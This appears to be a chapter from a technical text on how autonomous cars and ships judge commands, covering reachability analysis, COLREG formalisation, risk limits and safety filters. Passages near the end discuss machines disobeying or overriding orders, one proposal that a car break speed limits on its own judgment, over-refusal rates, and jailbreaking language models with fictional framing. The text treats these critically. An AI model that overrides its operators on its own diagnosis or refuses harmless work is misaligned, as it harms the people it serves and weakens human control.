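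A world model can also score well while making little use of the command. Over half a second, most cars keep doing what they were doing, so a model can infer most of the next action from past images. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026), in *Does the Action Matter?*, tested this with a small model that forecasts which parts of the image will be road, car, pedestrian and so on, up to 0.6 seconds ahead. Giving the model the car's true speed and rate of turn improved its score by at most 2.5 points out of 100 on one set of recordings and 0.6 on another. Giving it the action from a different drive lowered the score by up to 23.2 points on the first set and 7.0 on the second.

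The forecasts depended on the action far more than the gain in accuracy suggested. But no recording shows what would have happened under the substituted action, so a lower score proves that the forecast changed, but not that it changed correctly. Assessing a command depends on the change being correct, because the command may well require something other than what the car was about to do.

Generated video can look plausible but break physical laws, for example by showing a glass that shatters before anything hits it. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) uses the term "dynamical hallucinations" for such footage.

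After an incident, investigators may ask what would have happened if the car had done something else. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave two models the moments before an event and an alternative action, but not the recording of what followed. The models' predictions often left out the event under investigation, such as a car emerging from a side street. On a scale from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (the video matches a rerun of the same simulated world), the models averaged 0.38 and 0.31. Supplying the rest of the recording raised these scores to 0.70 and 0.67. The original predictions took about 45 seconds of computing for each second of driving, which is fast enough for an investigation but far too slow for a car in traffic.

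### Computing every position others could reach

Reachability analysis avoids guessing what other road users will do. It starts from a road user's measured position and speed, allows for measurement error, and applies every acceleration and change of direction that the road user could manage. The result is a region for each moment that contains every place the road user could be. The software computes a similar region for its own car, allowing for small deviations from the plan. If the two regions never overlap at the same moment, the plan is free of collisions, provided the assumptions behind them hold:

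O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to the end of the plan

Here O is the region that a vehicle might occupy, ∩ means the overlap of two regions, and ∅ means that there is none.

Much current work on cars builds on *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020). The paper describes a layer that checks each path the planner proposes before it reaches the controls. Its aim is "legal safety": the car never causes an accident as long as other road users keep to the traffic rules. In critical urban scenes recorded from real traffic, the car carried out only safe paths, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020), where the team worked, reported that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. The results are strong evidence that the layer can compensate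 for a bad planner. A bad order should be no harder to handle, because an order that passes through the planner also reaches the layer as a proposed path.

An earlier version, described in Pek, Koschi and Althoff's *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, calculates the regions by assuming that other vehicles can speed up or brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. After one second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second could be anywhere between 16 and 24 metres further on. After two seconds, the range is 24 to 56 metres. After four, the car could have stopped at 25 metres or be 144 metres away, so its possible positions cover 119 metres of road, even without lane changes. With a few such cars nearby, the predicted regions soon leave no free road.

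The earlier framework keeps the regions manageable by assuming that other vehicles do not reverse in their lane, move into a lane for oncoming traffic or accelerate beyond a set speed. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver. The framework also checks only short plans. On an ordinary processor, it took 16 milliseconds to check a 4-second plan on a motorway and 14 milliseconds to check a 5-second plan in a city.

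Reachability analysis gives a useful but strict answer for the two ships. If the other ship can turn in any direction but cannot exceed 8 knots, then after 17 minutes it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of about 2.2 miles around its starting point. If the ordered ship keeps its northerly course, it stays outside the growing circle because it is faster and already ahead. If it turns east, the circle reaches it after about 15 minutes. The analysis would therefore reject the full turn even if the other ship was not going to change course. Merchant ships do not turn at random, so a practical system, like the car software, would have to assume that the other ship will not enter most of the circle.

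Later work has tried to keep the guarantee while blocking less of the road. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachability analysis to driving actions proposed by a large language model. It uses the most likely paths of other vehicles to judge whether the car would break traffic rules, and the full regions those vehicles could reach to decide where the car must not be. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns reachable sets during the drive instead of fixing them all in advance. This may shrink the regions considerably, but a driver who has been predictable so far can still do something new.

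### Covering an unlimited future with a finite check

Checking the first five seconds of a predicted path does not by itself rule out a crash in the sixth. A vehicle may already be in a state where a crash is certain, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers call this an inevitable collision state. Suppose a car approaches the end of a slip road at 25 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 62.5 metres to stop. If its software predicts only two seconds ahead, the end of the road enters the prediction when it is 50 metres away, and the car can no longer stop in time.

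Something like this may have happened in Qu and colleagues' merging trials with the learned predictor. Eight of the 12 collisions involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp, after several steps in which every option looked dangerous. The software predicted the danger correctly but had never required the car to keep a safe option available. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) found the same weakness in a vehicle near the edge of its permitted area. Without a condition on where each plan had to end, the vehicle reached states from which no steering or braking could keep it inside.

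The remedy is to accept a step only if a safe manoeuvre to a safe resting state will still be available afterwards. In the earlier framework of Pek and colleagues, the checking layer takes the first part of the planner's proposed path and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a stop or swerving onto the shoulder. It approves the combination only if the whole path avoids every region that others could occupy. While the car drives the first part, the layer searches for a new fail-safe trajectory that branches off later. If it finds one in time, the car continues and may never need the old one. Otherwise the car follows the stored trajectory, which works even if the planning computer has failed.

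*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) proves by induction that a car that starts with a safe plan will have one at every later step. At each step, the car either finds a new safe plan or still has the unused remainder of the previous one. The guarantee holds however long the journey, although each check covers at most the next few seconds.

The proof needs a final state in which the car can remain forever, which on a road usually means standing still. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) specifies stopping "in a suitable location". The location matters because a car stopped on a level crossing is not safe. Even a parking space is safe only by convention. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) has to assume that a pedestrian can't reach the position of a properly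 parked car, although people do walk into parked cars. The assumption is reasonable, since hardly anyone would blame the car for such a collision.

In the two-ship example, the escape could be to turn back north and keep moving. If the ordered ship turns east, it can do this at any time during about the first 12 minutes and stay at least half a mile from the other ship, whatever the other ship does at up to 8 knots. This again assumes instant turns, and a real ship would have to turn back a few minutes sooner. The 17-minute plan as a whole fails under reachability analysis, but the ship could still turn east and decide later whether to continue. It cannot run north indefinitely, however, and will eventually need open water where it can stop safely or a place to anchor.

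### When the motion model or the assumptions are wrong

The proof holds only if the remainder of the old plan still works, which depends on the car being where the plan put it. In one test by Pek and colleagues, a car is travelling at 13.8 metres per second when a pedestrian about 20 metres ahead steps out against a red light. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 12 metres. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 24 metres, and a plan that software had verified as safe ends in a collision. Similarly, a motion model made for a ship with an empty hull would underestimate the stopping distance when the hull is full.

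Assumptions about other people can fail just as easily. The same test limits a pedestrian's acceleration to 0.6 metres per second squared, so a person walking at 1.4 metres per second could cover at most 4 metres in two seconds. If that person breaks into a run, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, they cover 6.8 metres in the same time and end up well outside the region meant to contain every position they could reach. Raising the limit would fix this case, but it would also make the car stop for many people who are only standing at the kerb.

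Dropping an assumption after a driver has broken it doesn't always help either. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line 60 metres away and both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, they meet in 1.5 seconds. The stored fail-safe trajectory was safe only if the other car stayed in its lane. Legal safety permits a collision in this case because the other driver caused it, though passengers might reasonably expect "safe" to mean more than that.

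Another gap is that the earlier framework takes only detected obstacles as its input, so a child hidden behind a parked van has no region unless the software adds an imaginary pedestrian wherever its view is blocked. The proof also covers only the dangers that its equations describe. A mathematical guarantee of this kind is still useful because it shows exactly which assumptions need checking, whereas a predictor's past success does not.

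### How far ahead cars and ships should look

A prediction should extend at least until the machine has finished the manoeuvre and could have reached a safe state. For a car in a city, this takes seconds, which fits the 5-second horizon that Pek and colleagues used. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. The two ships need at least 17 minutes, about 200 times as long as the city car. The software on the ship in the first section predicted three minutes ahead, far longer than a car needs, and missed the shoal.

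Predicting further ahead helps only while the prediction is accurate enough to distinguish a safe outcome from a dangerous one. In the simulations by Qu and colleagues, predictions that assumed constant velocity were typically about a metre off after two seconds, but in the worst 5% of cases they were off by more than 7.6 metres, roughly the width of two lanes. For the ships, a speed error of one knot becomes a position error of 0.28 miles after 17 minutes, almost as much as the predicted clearance. Predictions for ships remain useful for longer, mainly because ships change speed and course slowly and usually have more room, but ships also take so long to respond that they lose much of that advantage.

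Different dangers need to be predicted over different lengths of time. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (2019) divides collision avoidance among three layers in an autonomous surface vehicle (ASV). The top layer plans an energy-saving route, the middle one steers around moving vessels, and the lowest handles emergencies at short range. The ASV avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios, which included other vessels that ignored the collision rules. Three scenarios are too few to show how often it would succeed, but the division makes sense for assessing commands too. If a vessel is given a new destination, it needs to check the whole route, but the exact position of a fishing boat an hour from now hardly matters for that check.

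An autonomous car can sometimes follow a rule instead of making a long prediction. Nobody can predict how every car in a queue will move over the next two minutes, but the car can wait to enter a level crossing until there is room for the whole car on the far side, which requires only a map and a view of the exit.

### Effects that motion prediction cannot see

Some harm does not show up as a collision between predicted paths. Suppose a robotaxi is told to pull over and wait outside an ambulance station. The kerb is free, other traffic can get past, and every method described so far would allow the stop. Four minutes later an ambulance needs to leave, and the car is blocking it. The ambulance was parked indoors when the order arrived, so the car had nothing to track. The car could have predicted the problem only with other information, such as a map that marks emergency vehicle exits or a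 message from the ambulance dispatcher.

An order that is harmless when one vehicle carries it out can also cause harm when many do. If a control centre sends 200 cars down the same side street within two minutes, and the street can pass 30 cars a minute, 140 of them will still be waiting after that time. Clearing the queue takes almost five minutes more, and an ambulance on that street would be stuck in it. Each car may have predicted a clear run, because the street was clear when it made the prediction and it had no information about the other 199 orders. The same problem occurs when a port sends several ships to one anchorage and each ship's chart shows enough room.

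Only the control centre knows about all 200 orders, so it has to predict their combined effect before it sends them. Better sensors on the cars would not have prevented the queue.

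## Judging whether the predicted outcome is acceptable

Software that predicts the outcome of an order also needs a standard for judging whether that outcome is acceptable. For example, it may predict that turning east would bring the ordered ship within about 0.3 nautical miles of the other ship, but it must still determine whether that is too close. It can check the outcome against fixed traffic rules, compare the risk with a limit, or rank the outcome against those of other actions. It can also reason about the order itself, including the sender's goal. These methods can give different answers for the same order, and all of them depend on choices that someone has to make before the order arrives.

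### A collision rule as a formula

The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG) were written for human navigators. Their crossing rule applies when two power-driven ships on crossing paths risk colliding. The ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, and the other must hold its course and speed.

Krasowski and Althoff, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, translated this into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, improved the formula and used it to restrict the controller of a simulated container ship. Slightly simplified, and with their time limits filled in, it reads:

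crossing = collision possible ∧ other ship to starboard ∧ other ship heading left

G( lasting crossing ⇒ F[0 s, 130 s](turn to starboard) ∧ F[60 s, 200 s](¬ collision possible) )

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if the first part is true, the second must be too". G means the whole statement always holds, and F[a, b] means something becomes true at some moment between a and b. Whenever a crossing begins and would last at least 60 seconds if both ships carried on, the ship must turn at least 20° to starboard within 130 seconds. At some moment between 60 and 200 seconds, a collision must no longer be possible.

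"To starboard" covers directions from 5° to 112.5° to the right of the bow. A collision counts as possible if the ships' present courses would bring them closer together than about twice the other ship's length, and if the distance between them divided by their relative speed is at most 420 seconds. To allow for error, the software repeats the first check with its own ship going up to 1 metre per second faster or slower. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) keeps the same structure of position, heading and possible collision, but also requires the encounter to last for some time before the rule applies.

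### What the formula makes of the ordered turn

While the ordered ship heads north, the other ship is 124° to the right of its bow, in the sector behind it, and is falling further back, so the ships are not crossing. If the ordered ship turns to 090°, the other ship will be 34° to the right of its bow and heading left across its path. The ships will then be crossing with the other ship to starboard, so the ordered ship will have to give way if there is a risk of collision.

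Under the formula, there is no such risk at first, because the ships are 3.6 miles apart and their relative speed is 12.8 knots. That gives 17 minutes, well above the limit of 420 seconds (7 minutes). The crossing rule starts to apply about 10 minutes after the turn, when the ships are 1.5 miles apart. If the ship that received the order then turns another 20° to starboard, it passes behind the other ship at 0.61 miles instead of 0.31. These distances assume that both turns are instant.

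Software that evaluates the formula only when it receives the order will therefore approve the turn. If it evaluates the formula at every point along the predicted path, it will find that the ship must leave the ordered course ten minutes later. Even then, the order breaks no rule, because the formula governs what a ship does in an encounter, not whether it should enter one. A ship could obey a long series of orders that each create a new duty to give way and still comply with the crossing rule.

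The formula can also reject a sensible response. Suppose that the ordered ship, ten minutes after turning, slows from 10 knots to 5 instead of turning again. The other ship would then pass 0.78 miles ahead, a wider margin than the 20° turn provides, though the real figure would be smaller because a large ship can't halve its speed at once. Krasowski and Althoff's formula would still count slowing down as a violation because it requires a turn to starboard. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, judge compliance with the crossing rule by the distance between the ships, so slowing down could be acceptable under their test.

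Krasowski and Althoff trained one controller that could choose only actions the formulas allowed, and another that could choose any action but received penalties for risky behaviour. In simulations of about 600 artificial encounters, the restricted controller never collided and reached its goal in 86.3% of cases. The controller with penalties reached its goal in 90.7% but collided in 2.85%. When the researchers imposed the restriction on that controller after training, it had no collisions but reached its goal in only 47.6% of cases. Adding an assessment to a finished system can therefore make it safe but much less useful, apparently because the system keeps ending up in situations it did not learn to handle. All these encounters involved only one other ship, and the software received that ship's position without error.

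### "Ample time" and "good seamanship"

COLREG uses many terms without giving numbers for them. Pedersen and colleagues at the classification society DNV list "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance". Formalising such a term means choosing a number, and different people choose very differently. In their first version, Krasowski and Althoff treated any speed from zero to the ship's normal maximum as safe. That may be tolerable in the open water and good visibility they assumed, but a ship moving forwards can hardly break the rule. Pedersen and colleagues lower the maximum according to visibility, traffic and distance from the shore, each scored from 0 to 1. Their version is much closer to what a navigator would mean by safe speed, but it needs a weight for each factor, and COLREG provides none.

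Thresholds that seem reasonable separately can also conflict. The ship that has to hold its course may take avoiding action if the other fails to give way, and must do so once the danger becomes acute. Pedersen and colleagues suggest, purely as examples, that these two stages begin 7 and 5 minutes before the closest approach. Krasowski and Althoff's crossing rule also begins to apply at a horizon of 7 minutes (420 seconds). If the two ships in the example used these values, the ordered ship's duty to give way would begin just as the other ship became free to act. By the time the ordered ship's 130 seconds ran out, the other would have to act. Both ships could start turning at the same time while complying with their own formulas.

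"Good seamanship" is even harder to express as a formula. COLREG's Rule 8 requires avoiding action to show due regard for it, but the phrase refers to what a competent seafarer would do in the circumstances, including ones nobody listed in advance, rather than to a quantity such as time or distance. A formula can include particular examples, such as staying well clear of a fishing boat with nets out, but not the general instruction to notice whatever else matters. Courts and experienced mariners usually apply the standard afterwards, when they know which detail mattered.

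A proof that a ship follows the rules covers only one research group's version of them, but that version is written down. A maritime authority can read that "ample time" means seven minutes, disagree and change it, which it can't easily do with a neural network that has learned its own standard for ample time. Road engineers also have to work with ambiguous rules, and have found some help in court decisions. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, draws on these decisions as well as German road regulations and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, reports that current rules for junctions are too ambiguous for vehicles to apply directly.

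### Conflicting rules and uncertain positions

COLREG describes encounters between two ships, and a third ship can make its rules impossible to follow. Pedersen and colleagues simulated a ship heading east that met one ship head-on and another crossing from the northwest. COLREG required the eastbound ship to turn to starboard for the first and hold its course for the second. Krasowski and Althoff left such cases out because the regulations don't say how to resolve them.

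One partial answer is to score how well an action satisfies each rule. Pedersen and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1, where anything below zero is a violation. They also score the COLREG provision that allows a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, based on whether the zones around the two ships overlap. This lets software choose a small breach over a collision. But somebody still has to decide how large a breach of one rule to accept in order to reduce a breach of another.

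Even with two ships, the order of priority is open to dispute. In Krasowski and Althoff's scheme, a ship's duty to hold its course ranks below its duty to give way. If a fast ship overtakes a slow one on the slow ship's starboard side and then cuts across its bow, the geometry looks like a crossing, so the formulas require the slow ship to give way. But COLREG's overtaking rule keeps that duty with the overtaking ship until it is finally past and clear, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. Because the error is in the formulas, checking that a ship follows them would not reveal it.

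The formulas also give a false sense of precision when the other ship's movements are uncertain. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy with a one-metre model tug and a larger model drillship in a laboratory pool. For each moment of the next 2.5 seconds, the software calculates a region that should contain the drillship, based on about 100 runs in the pool and thousands of simulated ones. It then calculates the highest and lowest scores the encounter formula could give within that region. The tug takes avoiding action as soon as the highest score shows that an encounter is possible, even if it is unlikely.

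The new method was compared with ordinary temporal logic, which used only the centre of each region, and with a common method that uses the time to the closest approach. Each was tested in 40 encounters. The tug collided in five of them with ordinary temporal logic, in one with the closest-approach method and in none with the new method. The difference between five and none is fairly convincing evidence that the centre alone is a poor guide, especially as three of the five collisions happened in head-on encounters with waves. The difference between one and none could easily be chance, and the new method's true collision rate could still be as high as about 7%.

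### Setting a limit on risk

Fixed rules say little about many commands. No traffic rule covers whether a ship should enter a narrow anchorage with a faulty thruster, or whether a car should wait beside a building that is on fire. A more general method is to estimate the risk and compare it with a limit. Risk here means the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the harms:

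risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Suppose an order to leave a channel puts a ship aground in five of 100 predicted futures. If a grounding costs $2 million on average, the expected loss is $100,000. If the operator accepts an expected loss of at most $20,000 per order, the ship would reject this one.

A 1 in 20,000 chance of a $2 billion disaster also has an expected loss of $100,000, but most people would want much stronger reasons for accepting it than for accepting an occasional grounding. A limit on expected loss alone is therefore not enough. A separate cap on the probability of the worst outcomes would help. It would also avoid the need to put a dollar value on deaths, at least for orders that exceed the cap.

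The person who gives the order is usually the wrong one to set the limit on acceptable risk. A passenger who is late for a flight may accept a higher risk of a crash, but cyclists bear part of that risk and gain nothing from the trip. An operator has to pay for delays, so it may be tempted to set the limit too high. This is a good argument for having a public regulator set at least the limits on harm to outsiders and letting operators set stricter ones.

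A risk limit that looks strict for a single command can still allow frequent crashes across a fleet. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 robotaxis, about as many as Waymo had in early 2026, and each accepts 20 commands a day. If the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash per command and every command is at that limit, the fleet would have about four crashes a week. A regulator would do better to start from an acceptable number of crashes per year and divide it among the expected commands.

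The method depends on accurate probabilities, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. In the two-ship example, suppose the other ship's speed is equally likely to be anything between 7 and 9 knots. The chance that it passes within 0.1 miles of the ordered ship, if neither takes avoiding action, is then about 4%. If the range is half a knot wider at each end, from 6.5 to 9.5 knots, the chance is about 19%. With a limit of 10%, the order is acceptable in the first case but not in the second.

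Engineers usually handle uncertain predictions by using a pessimistic estimate and accepting that the machine will sometimes refuse a harmless order. This works well for speeds and positions, which they can measure many times, but much less well for rare events such as a steering failure in the middle of an ordered turn. The plausible probability of such a failure might range from one in a thousand to one in a million. If the acceptable limit falls within that range, the estimate cannot show whether the risk is acceptable.

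### When every option exceeds the limit

Doing nothing also carries a risk. Suppose a driverless car has broken down in a motorway lane but can still crawl, and a remote operator orders it onto the shoulder. The software estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance of a collision if the car moves and 1 in 500 if it stays. The highest acceptable chance is 1 in 10,000. If the software blocks every command that exceeds this limit, the car stays in the lane, where a collision is four times as likely.

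The limit should therefore apply only while at least one option satisfies it. When none does, the machine should take the least risky option and report that it has exceeded the limit. But a car that accepts a string of slightly risky orders may end up where every option exceeds the limit, so the limit no longer restrains it. When assessing each order, the car must therefore also check whether an acceptable option will remain afterwards, much as the fail-safe trajectories in the previous section keep a safe stop available.

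Krasowski and Althoff point out that COLREG does not define how to minimise the risk once another ship has failed to give way, so they could not prove that any emergency manoeuvre was the right one. They chose to have the ship usually steer behind the other one, but turn 90° if the two are nearly head-on and speed up if the other is approaching from almost directly behind and is still fairly distant. No simulated ship collided while using these manoeuvres, which is good evidence that they work when only two ships are involved, but it does not show that they minimise the risk.

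### Ranking simulated outcomes

Ranking actions by their predicted outcomes avoids the need to set a limit. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a "consequence engine" that does this. The robot carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which it runs forwards for each action it could take next. It scores what happens to itself and to anyone nearby in each case, and picks the action with the best score. It repeats this cycle as it moves.

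In tests of the consequence engine, small robots stood in for people. When one of them headed towards a danger zone on the floor, the robot with the engine left its own route to get in the way. When two headed for danger at once, it sometimes switched back and forth between them and reached neither in time.

A vessel that dithers between two equally good options can fail at both. Suppose a rescue boat lies midway between two people in the water, each 200 metres away, and both can stay afloat for 60 seconds. At 5 metres per second the boat reaches either of them in 40 seconds, so it can save one. If it sets off towards the first and turns back for the second after 15 seconds, it arrives after 70 seconds and saves nobody. It can reach the second person in time only if it turns back within the first 10 seconds. Because the two options score almost the same, a slight error in a measured position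 can reverse their ranking whenever the boat compares them again.

Engineers can reduce this by making the boat stick to its choice unless another option becomes better by a clear margin. But the margin has to shrink if new information is good enough, or the boat will keep going towards someone another vessel has already picked up.

Ranking has an advantage over a pass-or-fail test of the order to turn east, because the software can also compare actions that nobody asked for. If the ship turns east at 10 knots, it passes the other ship at 0.31 miles. Slowing to 6 knots during the turn increases that distance to 1.2 miles, which is much safer and still sends the ship where the traffic service wants it.

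In the same example, continuing north is the safest option, so a ship that ranked its options only by clearance would never obey this order. The score needs to give some credit for obedience, but once obedience and safety are on the same scale, enough of one can outweigh the other. Krasowski and Althoff's controller with penalties may illustrate the danger. It gained 50 points for reaching its goal, lost 50 for a collision and lost smaller amounts for risky encounters, and it was still colliding after three million training steps. Poor learning could explain some of those collisions, but the scoring did not rule them out.

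### Vetoing instead of ranking

One solution is to remove unacceptable options before ranking the rest. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed an ethical governor that does this for armed military robots. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out, and checks each proposal against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If an action would violate one, the governor blocks it, no matter how useful it would be. The consequence engine, by contrast, would accept a bad action if all the others were worse.

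A veto protects against the kind of trade that worried critics of ranking, but it needs a harmless alternative. An armed robot can hold its fire, and a car in a city can usually stop. A loaded ship at 10 knots has no equivalent, because it will travel a long way whatever the software forbids, and stopping may leave it in the path of another ship. To work on a ship, a governor designed for weapons therefore needs some provision for the case where it would block every option.

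Qu and colleagues' simulated car combined a veto with a preference in roughly this way, choosing among five actions according to predicted collisions and the passenger's request. A weakness remained when cars became trapped near the end of the ramp. Every option was then dangerous, and a check that could only mark options as dangerous could not help the car choose among them.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

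Rules, limits and rankings all judge the outcome and pay little attention to the fact that somebody asked for it. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz started from the order. In *Sorry, I can't do that* (2015), they proposed that a robot should accept a directive only if it meets five conditions, which amount to these questions:

1. Does the robot know how to do it?
2. Is the robot physically able to do it?
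3. Can the robot do it now, given its other goals and their priority?
4. Does the person's role oblige the robot to do it?
5. Would doing it violate any principle the robot must respect?

The ordered ship meets the first four conditions. It can turn, nothing prevents it from turning now, and a traffic service has the standing to ask. Whether it should accept the order depends on the fifth, and judging that requires the predicted crossing and some rule or limit to compare it with. The five conditions therefore don't replace the other methods, but they show which condition an order fails. A ship with a jammed rudder should give a different reply from one that could turn but would hit someone.

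In a demonstration, a person told a small robot standing on a table to walk forwards, and it refused because there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, it walked. This was sensible if the promise was true, but the robot couldn't check that. The same procedure in a vehicle would let anyone with the right role remove a safety objection by offering an assurance. An operator's assurance that the road behind a van is clear needs at least as much checking as the original order.

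### Intelligent disobedience

An order can pass all five conditions and still be the first step of a bad plan. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of a robot guiding a blind person. The next turn the person asks for is safe, but the route leads to a crossing they can't safely use. The robot can still get them to their destination by proposing another route now. Judging only the turn would miss the danger, as it would for the ship that turned safely towards a shoal.

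Mirsky's model, developed with Peter Stone, takes its name from the training of guide dogs, which refuse a command to go forward if a car is coming. The model has five steps. The robot starts with global objectives that always apply, such as keeping its handler safe. It then works out the local objective, which is what the person wants now, and infers their plan for achieving it. Next, it checks whether this plan is consistent with the objectives. If it isn't, the robot mediates, which can mean asking a question, proposing another plan or refusing.

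*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression, who asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot suggests chewing gum that is nearby. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants the cigarettes that may be inside. His health is a global objective and the home forbids smoking, so the robot declines, explains why and suggests meditation or talking to a nurse.

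The inference could easily be wrong. The bag might contain a phone, as Paster and colleagues acknowledge, and a robot whose list of ways to relax includes only gum, meditation and smoking cannot infer that. They also concede that the model assumes the person and the robot share the same goals. Mohammed might prefer smoking to better health, in which case the robot is overruling him rather than helping him. The model also has no rule for what to do when several people want different things, which is normal for a ship dealing with its owner, a port and a vessel in distress. Paster and colleagues proposed testing the model in simulations and a multiplayer game, but the paper reports no results.

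Inferring the plan behind a command can still be useful where the possible plans are few and the robot can ask. A traffic service that orders a ship east probably wants it out of the way of something. If the ship's software infers this, it can offer to slow down as it turns, or to leave the channel later, and the service can say whether either would do. Guessing a passenger's plan is riskier. Someone who asks a robotaxi to stop at the side of a dark road may be ill, may have seen a friend or may be afraid of another passenger. A car that guesses wrong and argues could do more harm than one that looks for the nearest safe place to stop.

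Mirsky extends the idea well beyond refusing commands, suggesting that a car with a higher level of autonomy might exceed the speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. The comparison with guide dogs offers little support for this. A dog that refuses to step into the road usually delays its handler by a few seconds, and the handler can try again, whereas a car that decides to speed puts strangers at risk based on its own diagnosis. Mirsky accepts that systems do not yet show this higher level of disobedience and recommends starting with fully cooperative settings, clear boundaries and human designers in ultimate control.

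### Deception and needless refusals

If a machine can set aside instructions for good reasons, people can also give it false reasons. People already get language models to ignore their safety rules by presenting a harmful request as fiction or a hypothetical, and Mirsky warns that an ability to disobey could let users turn a system against its own safeguards. If a car may break the speed limit in a medical emergency, anyone in a hurry has a reason to claim one. Mirsky suggests a second layer of protection around the mechanism for disobeying. For a vehicle, the simplest version would let reasoning about an order make the car more cautious, for example by stopping it, but never less cautious, however persuasive the story.

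This protects against hazardous commands but also leads to more refusals of harmless ones. Because nearly all commands are harmless, even a low rate of wrongful refusals can make most refusals mistaken. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a car refuses 95% of hazardous commands and 2% of harmless ones. In 100,000 commands, it would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 1,998, so about 95% of its refusals would be mistakes.

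Remote operators who see this every day will learn to expect refusals to be wrong. If they can override a refusal, they will probably do so quickly, including in some of the 95 cases where it was correct. Cutting wrong refusals to 0.1% would leave about 100 of them, so roughly half of all refusals would be justified and worth checking. Developers who report only how many hazardous commands a system catches leave out how often its refusals are wrong, which determines whether operators will take those refusals seriously.

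## Carrying out, changing or refusing the command

When a traffic service orders a ship to turn due east, the ship can obey at once, obey later, alter the order, ask for confirmation or refuse. If it refuses, it can continue as before or stop. The table applies these responses to the two ships from the earlier sections, with an illustrative minimum separation of one nautical mile. It again assumes that ships turn instantly and that the other ship keeps its course and speed.

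| Response | What the ship does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Turns to 090° now | Passes 0.31 miles from the other ship |
| Obey later | Heads north for a while, then turns to 090° | Collides if it waits 12 minutes, and must wait about 50 to pass a mile ahead |
| Alter the order | Turns to 109° now | Passes a mile behind the other ship |
| Ask for confirmation | Heads north until the service replies | Safe for now, but the prediction goes out of date |
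| Refuse and continue | Keeps heading north | Stays clear of the other ship, but not where the service wants it |
| Refuse and stop | Slows to a halt | The other ship passes 3 miles to the east, but this one may block the channel |

Here a short wait is worse than obeying at once. Asking for confirmation also causes a delay, so the ship has to repeat its prediction when the service replies.

When a ship asks the service to confirm an order, it can include the consequence it predicts: "On 090° we would pass 0.3 miles from the northbound ship. Do you still want us to turn?" This gives the service information it may not have had, whereas "Please confirm 090°" only checks that the ship received the order correctly.

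### The smallest safe change

Software that alters an order has to decide how much to alter it. A safety filter passes a command through if it is safe and otherwise makes the smallest change that renders it safe. Engineers write this as an optimisation:

choose u to minimise (u − c)ᵀ Q (u − c)

subject to:

x₁ = f(x₀, u)

x₁ is within the safety limits

x₁ leaves a safe way out

Here c is the commanded action, such as a course and speed, and u is the action the machine will take. The motion model f predicts the next state, x₁, from the present state, x₀. Q sets the weight of each kind of change. With weights a for course and b for speed, the quantity to minimise is a × (change of course)² + b × (change of speed)². If the command meets all the conditions, the smallest change is zero and the machine carries out the command exactly.

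The last condition serves the same purpose as the fail-safe trajectory a car keeps in reserve. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) compute in advance a set of states from which some action can always keep the machine safe. Their filter needs to check only one step ahead, because any action that keeps the machine in this set leaves another such action available. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) describes a filter for ships that predicts several steps ahead and requires the path to end in such a set. Computing the set in advance makes the filter fast, but Chaubey and colleagues' method needs a simple motion model that never changes, so it suits a small robot better than a cargo ship, which handles differently when loaded.

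### The corrected ship order

On any course between about 58° and 109°, the ship that received the order would come within a mile of the other ship. The ordered course of 090° is inside this range, so the filter chooses the nearer edge, 109°, which is 19° from the order, while 58° is 32° away. The ship passes a mile behind the other after 14 minutes and can turn to 090° about a minute later. On 58° it would cross ahead of the other ship, which COLREG's crossing rule requires a give-way ship to avoid if it can.

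The smallest change happens to be the right one in this case. If the service had ordered 080°, 058° would have been nearer than 109°, and a filter that checked only the distance would have sent the ship across the other vessel's bow. The filter therefore also needs to apply the crossing rule.

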